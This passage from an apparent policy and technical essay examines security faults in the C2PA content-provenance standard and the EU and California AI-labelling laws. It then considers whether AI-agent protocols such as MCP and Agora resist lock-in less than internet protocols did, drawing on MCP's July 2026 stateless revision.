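They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five, which is harsher than their evidence about the signatures themselves. In their model, the camera and the validator did agree on the assertions. Golaszewski and his co-author Neal Krawetz even wrote in the abstract of a February talk that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making changes to the record evident. They also considered stolen keys in reaching the April verdict. Someone who has a stolen key can sign anything, and a validator that never checks for revoked certificates will accept it.

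### The Nikon certificate

In 2025 Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate that November. *How to Build C2PA Signing Into a Cloud Media Pipeline*, a blog post by the consultancy SoftwareSeni, dates the demonstration to September and reports that Nikon revoked every C2PA certificate it had issued, which also cast doubt on honest photographers' pictures.

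Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues checked a forged image with two validators that C2PA had certified. Adobe's validator reported that the signature was valid and Verifieddit reported that it was invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Honest Nikon owners had lost their certificates, while a forgery still passed in Adobe's validator. By contrast, when eMudhra's keys proved unsafe, the four big browser makers blocked them within four days.

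The case also counts against the conformance programme. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says the programme ensures products behave consistently. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme relied largely on companies' own reports, did not examine the products' behaviour or code, and set no security requirements for validators.

### How two privacy choices became faults

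C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect readers' privacy. The only method it allows is OCSP, in which the app asks a server whether a particular certificate has been revoked. If a phone uses a new certificate for each picture, as the Pixel 10 does, the server can effectively tell which picture a reader is checking.

Golaszewski and colleagues would make the checks compulsory but use certificate revocation lists, which C2PA forbids. An app downloads the whole list and searches it on the reader's device, so the server's operator can tell that someone fetched the list but not which picture they were looking at. A list of 100,000 entries at 40 bytes each would take up four megabytes, which is manageable for a phone. Using one certificate per picture would make the lists longer, because a compromised phone that had taken 5,000 pictures would add 5,000 entries instead of one. Longer lists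 are a drawback, but a much smaller one than accepting keys known to be compromised.

The other choice concerns the "exclusion range", a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover. It lets an editor remove a photograph's location without invalidating the signature, but it also lets anyone change the location. Golaszewski and colleagues put a false location into a picture from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified validator displayed it without a warning. C2PA had listed the Pixel 10 at its highest level of assurance.

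They suggest additional signatures instead. For example, Ana's camera could sign the location separately from the picture. Her newspaper could then delete the location and its signature together, but nobody could substitute a different location without the camera's key. This would protect her privacy just as well as the exclusion range does, and readers could rely on any location that remained.

### Timestamps and expired certificates

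A camera or program can send its signature to a timestamp authority, which signs a statement of when the signature arrived. Nothing in the signed record refers to this timestamp, so someone can remove it and attach another. Suppose Ana photographs the police on 3 May, and an official who wants to discredit her circulates a copy with a timestamp from 10 May. A validator may show the later date without warning that the timestamp may have been replaced. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the attack should make a picture look newer but not older, though that could still be enough to cast doubt on a witness.

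Putting a timestamped statement inside the signed record would prevent the substitution. Apple (2026) describes a similar approach in Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. The phone collects a signed time every 15 minutes on average, and gets another after it takes a picture. Both go into the record, so the picture must have been taken between the two times.

Some genuine records also stop passing verification. An image that the Arizona Secretary of State's office signed in a C2PA pilot passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a record that fails after 12 months is of little use to them.

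### C2PA's changes and Apple's alternative

Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, include some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. The changes they still consider necessary include strict revocation checks, secure timestamps, protection for the whole file and independent audits of certified products.

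C2PA's news page lists no reply to the paper through the end of July. C2PA does concede in its security document that the standard can't stop someone from completely removing a record.

Apple built its own system. The iPhone's camera sensor signs the unprocessed picture, and Apple's servers later turn it into a viewable image and add the same Apple signature to every photographer's pictures. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether two pictures came from one phone. Apple can still revoke fraudulent pictures without revealing who took them. Apple criticises C2PA systems for tying pictures to a device or a person, though this is less true of the Pixel 10, which uses each certificate only once.

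Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, praises Apple's design for separating trust from identity. Gregory helped shape C2PA through WITNESS, so he isn't a natural critic of the coalition. But Apple doesn't say in its technical paper whether its fraud checks catch a photograph of a screen. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) raised the same problem and pointed out that photographers' anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple's design shows that strong revocation and privacy can coexist, at least when one company controls the sensor, the phone and the servers.

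### Records that pass and still mislead

Repairing all these faults would not stop people from misusing valid records. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and its report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) warns of "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Suppose the official uses an AI tool to change a small patch of sky in Ana's photograph. The tool signs an accurate record that AI modified the picture. A website then labels the picture as AI-modified, and viewers conclude that the police violence was invented. The report recommends showing viewers where the edits are and, if possible, a small copy of the original.

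Young and colleagues also recommend combining signed records with invisible watermarks, so that an app can recover a record that a website has stripped. In their view, fingerprints are too unreliable for this, though useful to human investigators. They would show the public only results that meet a high standard of confidence, which ordinary offline cameras can't reach without secure hardware. They acknowledge that people may then distrust genuine pictures that have no such result.

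Watermarks and signed records can also contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 AI images, watermarked them, and signed them with records that described ordinary editing and left out the AI origin. The records were valid and the watermarks still identified the images as synthetic, but neither check used the other's result.

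Nemecek and colleagues say that the specification permits the omission. C2PA's guidance does require the record of newly created content to state its source type, but the false records described the images as edited, not created. The researchers also signed with certificates they had made themselves, which a reader's app would report as valid but not trusted. An attacker who wanted the trusted label would need a certified tool that allowed the same omission.

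The proposed remedy is to check both signals together. This correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including compressed and cropped ones, but the test used one known watermark and assumed an attacker who doesn't try to remove it. A general checking app would need access to many companies' watermark detectors. OpenAI's public tool already checks for both C2PA records and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, but it covers only content made with OpenAI's products.

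### Who adds the records and who removes them

Besides the Pixel 10, products that support C2PA include Nikon, Leica and Sony cameras and Adobe Photoshop, according to Nemecek and colleagues. Epstein writes in *C2PA and media authentication* that forensic examiners mostly see C2PA records on AI output. Yet Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 18 percent of AI image generators used C2PA-style labels and 38 percent had adequate watermarks. Apple has chosen SynthID for AI-generated pictures in iOS 27, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026).

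C2PA said in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. This figure counts organisations and does not measure how many pictures reach readers with their provenance records intact.

Many platforms don't preserve manifests. The software engineer Sean Goedecke reports that a picture sent as a Facebook message loses its manifest, although Facebook's owner, Meta, has been on C2PA's steering committee since 2024. Goedecke thinks cost is one obstacle, because a manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. At 100 kilobytes each, the manifests for a billion pictures would take up 100 terabytes. TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026, which may help, but Meta's example shows that committee members don't always preserve manifests.

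Google and Meta also label AI images by reading IPTC fields, an older format for captions and credits (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining IPTC metadata*). These fields are unsigned, and anyone can delete the one that marks an image as AI-generated or add it to a real photograph. The format is weaker than Content Credentials, but it was already in place and the companies found it good enough to use.

### What the laws require

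Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it binds companies that provide or use AI systems and covers content that looks authentic but isn't. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, a short news item, gives the date as 2 December. The later date probably applies to systems already on the market in August.

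The Act doesn't prescribe a method. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Digimarc, a watermarking company that contributed to the code, says the code's technical guidance is a strong match for C2PA.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. Among other duties, these companies must offer a free tool for checking whether their own systems made or altered a picture, video or recording. ComplexDiscovery expects California's rules to become a practical baseline, because companies are unlikely to build a different system for each state.

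A 2025 amendment, AB 853, extends the law to large online platforms from 1 January 2027 and to makers of cameras and phones a year later. Platforms will have to show users the provenance data they find and must not knowingly strip it, which addresses the problem Goedecke describes. The law refers to widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. It doesn't name C2PA either, but C2PA is the most likely candidate.

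Neither law's text therefore locks in C2PA's design, but both laws could still do so in practice. A company that has built its compliance around C2PA and persuaded a regulator that this is sufficient has little reason to switch to something better. The threat of a penalty also pushes companies to adopt whatever is available. Apple's use of SynthID shows that companies still have some choice.

The legal duties may also go beyond what the technology can do safely. California now requires the largest AI companies to offer public detection tools, but Young and colleagues warn that a public watermark detector needs extra safeguards, because an attacker can keep altering an image and testing it until the detector finds nothing. Text is even harder to mark reliably. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text from its Claude models,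 but Young and colleagues say that paraphrasing can defeat any text watermark.

### Repairs after the mandates

Both laws took effect on 2 August, when the C2PA specification still had the faults that Golaszewski and colleagues had reported in April. C2PA had announced a guide to labelling AI content on 31 July.

These faults matter less for labelling AI content than for proving that a photograph is real. An AI company that wants to obey the law can mark its images truthfully whether or not validators check for revoked certificates. A person who wants to deceive can remove the mark, which is easier than exploiting any of the faults. A stolen key or a false location is a much greater risk to someone who relies on a signed photograph in court.

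The faults also differ in how much harm a delay does.

| Fault | Repair | Does it help with existing files? |
|---|---|---|
| Validators accept revoked certificates | Update the validators | Yes |
| Validators contradict each other | Set stricter rules and test the products | Yes |
| Someone can replace a timestamp | Put the time inside the signed record | No |
| Parts of the file have no protection | Sign those parts when the file is made | No |

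C2PA could require revocation checks as a condition of certification even after the laws have greatly increased the number of signed files, because there are comparatively few validators. It has less time to fix timestamps and exclusion ranges. California's law applies to camera makers from 2028, and every picture their products sign before the fix will permanently keep those weaknesses.

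## Whether agent infrastructure locks in less firmly than internet protocols did

Agent software may be as easy to repair as C2PA's validators. A few large companies run the most popular assistants, most developers use the same few development kits, and AI can help them rewrite their code. If this makes agent protocols much easier to change than internet protocols were, the history of email and routing is a poor guide, and designers have less need to settle every safety feature before adoption.

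However, lock-in can affect several parts of a system. The message format is the layout of a request, such as the one Ana's assistant sends to her bank. A trust relation is one party's willingness to accept another's word, as when the bank accepts tokens from a certain login service. A default is what software does if nobody changes the settings, and governance determines who may change the rules. MCP's revision of 28 July 2026, the best test of lock-in so far, mainly concerned message formats.

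### What the July 2026 revision broke

Under the previous version, Ana's assistant began with a handshake. It sent the bank's server the protocol version and features it supported, and the server replied with its own and a session number. The assistant acknowledged the reply and attached the session number to every later request. If the bank ran three copies of its server, it had to send all of Ana's requests to the copy that held her session or give the copies a shared store of sessions.

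The July version removed the handshake and the sessions, so any copy can answer any request.

| | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on version and features | A handshake at the start | Every request states them |
| Remembering earlier requests | A session number | The server issues a reference, such as a basket number, and the model passes it back |
| Asking the user something during a task | The server asks over a connection it keeps open | The server returns its question, and the client repeats the request with the answer |

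A client that supports only one of these versions can't work with a server that supports only another. *Safely Rolling Out the July 28 MCP Update with agentgateway* (Sun, 2026) describes a trial in which an old server rejected a new-style request because the request had no session ID.

The project had announced the plan in December 2025 and froze the text on 21 May. According to the Model Context Protocol preview, the ten weeks before release were for makers of clients and development kits to test the changes on real workloads. The four best-supported official kits, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, were ready on release day. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement said developers who relied on session numbers would have some work to do.

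### Running both versions

Most developers don't have to choose between the versions. Sun ran a simple server program without changes on an old and a new release of FastMCP, a framework for building servers. With the new release, the program answered clients using either version of the protocol.

Moving live traffic was harder. Sun set a gateway to send 10 percent of requests to the new server, and 20 of 100 old-style calls failed. An old-style call sends its handshake and its request separately. If the gateway chooses a server separately for each, the two go to different servers with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent, and the second server doesn't recognise the session. Sun's test client then gave up, whereas a normal client would try again.

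Some developers had to write their own code to support both versions. Inside Java, a site run by Oracle's Java team, published an example using Helidon, a Java framework that did not yet support the July version. The example server checks the version named in each request, then sends new-style requests to a small adapter and the rest to Helidon. Both routes lead to the same application code.

The release also introduced a rule for retiring features, set out in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026). The project must first declare a feature deprecated and explain what developers should use instead. At least twelve months must pass between the release that deprecates a feature and the release that removes it. The maintainers can shorten this to 90 days if the feature has a known security hole that nobody can fix in place. They can also leave a deprecated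 feature in the specification indefinitely.

In November the project moved to a fixed schedule, with releases at the end of March and September (Model Context Protocol (2026)). The first regular release that could drop features deprecated in July 2026 is therefore due on 28 September 2027. Those features include dynamic registration, the login feature with the widespread flaw, which the maintainers could remove sooner by using the faster route.

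Software can keep a feature after it is removed from the specification. Delimarsky notes that kits may keep supporting the feature for as long as they support an older version of MCP that included it. Developers can plan around the date the rule gives them, but the rule doesn't force them to upgrade.

### How many have moved

Several large providers adopted the new version of MCP within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. GitHub updated its server before the official release, and Cloudflare supported the new version on the first day. But the foundation oversees MCP, and its article covers only companies that adopted the version quickly. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said the company's own products did not yet support it but would.

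There appears to be no public count of how many clients or servers had adopted the July version by early December 2026. The foundation's published usage figures don't separate the versions. For example, the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level.

An earlier change suggests the likely pace. In March 2025 MCP replaced HTTP+SSE, its original way of carrying messages over the web. About a year later, 93 percent of the servers counted by Bloomberry (2026), a vendor, used the replacement and 7 percent still used the old method. Clients may have been slower to switch. According to a source cited in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), more than half of MCP clients supported only the old method.

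In a fast-growing system, a new format can become dominant without much migration, so the 93 percent figure doesn't mean that 93 percent of old servers switched. Suppose 5,000 servers used the old method when the replacement appeared and none of them ever switched. If the total then grew to 70,000 and every new server used the replacement, the old method's share would fall to about 7 percent.

This differs from the internet of the 2000s, and it helps with safety features that new servers get by default. It helps less if clients must keep accepting unprotected servers to support the remaining 7 percent, because an attacker can pretend to be one of them.

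### An upgrade that paid for itself

The July revision was an easy test in one important respect, because the companies that had to do the work also gained from it. GitHub no longer had to write to a database each time a client connected or read from it on every request. In the adoption formula used earlier, s was larger than c for a company like GitHub, so it had reason to upgrade even if nobody else did.

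Many safety features have the opposite incentives. OX Security's manifest proposal, which Anthropic declined, would have protected users, but server authors would have done the work and gotten little in return. The July release was also less strict about security changes than about format changes, and it left dynamic registration in place for now.

The revision is therefore good evidence that MCP's developers can replace a message format quickly when they want to, but weak evidence that they would accept an equally disruptive change for someone else's safety. The maintainers could make developers more likely to adopt a safety rule by putting it in the same release as a feature they want. The July version did this to some extent, since a client that adopts it must also stop reusing one login service's credentials with another.

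### Central updates and a few suppliers

Some internet protocols were hard to change because they depended on equipment in other people's buildings, such as the middleboxes that delayed TLS 1.3. Most AI agents are software that their makers can update remotely. When OpenAI changes ChatGPT, for example, users don't have to install anything.

But hardware was only one reason the internet was slow to adopt security fixes. Domain owners could adopt DNSSEC or DMARC without buying new machines, and both still spread slowly. Each owner had to decide to adopt them, and the operators of tens of thousands of MCP servers would likewise each have to decide to adopt a new standard. A central update reaches Ana's client but not the server her assistant contacts.

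Use seems to be concentrated, which helps. Anthropic says its directory lists just over 950 servers, which millions of people use every day. Persuading their operators would probably protect many more people than persuading the same number chosen at random. Anthropic could also remove servers whose operators refused, which is the kind of pressure browser makers put on websites.

The shared kits help in a similar way, because a safer default in a kit reaches every new program built with it. The main official kits get almost half a billion downloads a month, though this isn't a count of developers, since an automated system may download the same kit every time it rebuilds a program. Existing programs change only when their developers install the new release. Under the November schedule, the project will no longer delay a release for a late kit, so developers using some languages, such as Java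 and Ruby, may sometimes have to wait for support.

### Programs that translate and AI that adapts

If two programs use different versions of a protocol, a third can translate between them. Li and colleagues describe a gateway at Alibaba Cloud that gives an agent a single MCP connection and contacts each server in a version that server supports. The gateway can also convert an MCP call into a request to an older web service that was not designed for agents. This conversion doesn't use an AI model and typically takes no more than 143 microseconds.

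Translation works well between formats that carry the same information, but it can't supply information that was never there. If Ana's bank starts requiring signed proof that she approved each payment, a gateway can rearrange an old assistant's request into the new layout, but it can't produce Ana's signature. It could sign in her place, but then the bank would be trusting the gateway. Translation can also reduce the harm from lock-in while prolonging the use of the old version, because people can keep their old software for longer.

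AI can help developers with the upgrade. GitHub (2026) recommends giving its coding assistant, Copilot, access to MCP's official conformance tests so that it can check its own work. The advice is sensible because an upgrade with a written specification and tests is a well-defined task, but GitHub doesn't measure how much time this approach saves. Making the rewriting easier lowers c in the adoption formula, which could matter a lot for small developers, though someone with access to the server still has to install the upgrade.

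An AI agent might also cope with a change without anyone rewriting its software. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 12 models 201 tasks before and after altering the tools on 123 MCP servers. For example, a tool for finding train tickets gained a minimum price setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did 13.7 percent worse with the altered tools, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 14.4 percent worse. New or modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing tools that a task didn't need made almost no difference.

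Newer models have replaced both and probably adapt better. Liu and colleagues also found that adding memory and planning modules helped. But they changed the tools, not the protocol, so their results don't show whether an agent could handle a new version of MCP by itself. An agent that guesses how to use an unfamiliar format may be useful for finding trains, but a bank that requires proof of Ana's approval should reject a guess.

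### Agents that agree on their own format

Agora goes furthest in this direction. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, designed it so that AI agents could invent formats as they needed them. Their first demonstration involved one agent that managed bookings for guided tours and another that provided weather forecasts:

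1. The tour agent asks for a forecast in ordinary English, and the weather agent answers in English.
2. After several such exchanges, the cost of running a language model each time adds up, so the two agree on a fixed format. The request contains a place and a date, and the reply contains the temperature, the rainfall and a one-word description.
3. They write this down in a "protocol document" and identify it by its hash.
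4. Each agent writes a small program to handle messages in this format.
5. From then on, the tour agent sends the hash with each request, and the programs exchange the data without using a language model.

If a program fails, the agents can go back to English. Other agents can download the document and use the same format without approval from a central body.

Agreeing on the format and writing the programs cost 4.3 cents, compared with 2 cents for an average exchange in English, so the format was cheaper by the third use. Marro and colleagues then connected 100 agents and gave them 1,000 tasks, such as ordering food or booking a room. The tasks cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with English alone.

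If agents can replace a format in a few messages for a few cents, a bad one need not last for decades. But some parts of Agora stay fixed. Every message travels over HTTPS in a wrapper that holds the message's content, a hash of the document defining its format, and a list of places to download that document. If the wrapper turned out to be faulty, agents everywhere would have to change together.

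Marro and colleagues also set the links between the agents by hand, so the agents negotiated how to communicate but not whom to trust. The researchers ran all 100 agents and included no attacker. On an open network, a dishonest shop's agent could propose a format with no field for Ana's spending limit. The agents could use the hash to check that they had the same document, but not that the document was safe. Someone would have to decide in advance which protections agents aren't allowed to negotiate away, and that decision would be as hard to change as any other shared rule.

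### Speed, abandoned servers and old features

Lock-in could also be stronger for agent protocols, because MCP spread much faster than the internet did and its designers have less time before changes become difficult. If the number of servers doubles every six months, a fix that every server needs will have to reach four times as many after a year's delay. The Agentic AI Foundation tells operators that questions about running shared servers are "easier to answer early than to retrofit".

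Abandoned servers are another concern, because nobody will upgrade them. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in MCP's official registry in August 2026. Of the 17,190 that listed a usable GitHub address for their code, 2,548 (about 15 percent) pointed to code that was no longer there. About 59 percent of all servers had published only one version, although some of those were new.

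However, many neglected servers don't keep running. Liu and colleagues checked a set of remote servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52 percent. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 servers found on the internet were unreachable about three days later, probably because many were temporary. A server that has disappeared can't hold back a new version, so the bigger obstacle is an abandoned server that still works and that people depend on. Local servers are more likely to cause this problem, because a copy like Ana's stays on the user's computer after its author has lost interest.

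Old features can survive because someone still needs them. At a maintainers' meeting in March 2026, according to Delimarsky, large companies that use MCP described endless support for past versions as "corrosive tech debt". Keboola began retiring one old feature, HTTP+SSE, only in April 2026, a year after MCP replaced it (Keboola's *SSE Transport Deprecation*). The project's own documents differ on how much longer HTTP+SSE will remain. Delimarsky's policy allows the maintainers to remove it after three months, but the project promised a year in its July announcement.

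MCP can also drop features quickly. It added support for sending requests in batches in March 2025 and removed it that June. Few developers could have come to depend on it in three months, so the removal supports the view that early changes are easy to make.

### Trust, defaults and control

The July revision changed much less about who trusts whom. Companies are now connecting MCP to the systems that manage their employees' accounts, such as Okta and Microsoft Entra. According to Anthropic, an administrator can approve a server once, and employees then get access based on their existing groups. A software update can handle a change to MCP's message format, but a company that switches to a different account system has to move its employees' accounts and groups, check who should have access to what, and persuade outside services to accept the new system.

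Payments would probably be even harder. Ana, her bank, the shop and the company behind her agent would need to agree on what counts as her approval and on who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. Software that translates the messages can't settle who bears the loss. This is a prediction based on how such systems work, and the July revision didn't test it.

Users can also keep trusting a server after it changes, without anyone checking whether they should. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. The servers were easy to change, and MCP didn't notify users who had already installed them. Most of these moves may have been harmless changes of hosting company, but a server that turned malicious could move in the same way.

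The revision left authorization optional and didn't change who makes decisions. Under the new policy, the core maintainers approve each deprecation and removal, and the lead maintainers can veto them. This concentrated control probably made the clean break possible, but the control is hard to change because outsiders can't remove the people who hold it.

### Devices and laws

Remote updates are less of an advantage when an agent runs inside a physical device. Morabito and Tatipamula point to the Mirai botnet, which attackers built by taking over millions of cameras and video recorders. Many such devices had built-in passwords and software that nobody could update. Robots and medical devices cost more and are usually better maintained, but an owner who updates only some of them ends up running several versions at once, each of which may need its own safety approval. These devices are still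 a small concern for MCP, whose servers mostly connect agents to software, but they would matter much more if manufacturers built today's agent protocols into equipment meant to last for 20 years.

A law that named a protocol could also make it harder to replace, because changing it might then require a new law or a regulator's approval. The US government's order to buy OSI didn't lock it in, but OSI had few users at the time. A legal requirement is more likely to entrench a standard that companies have already built into their products.
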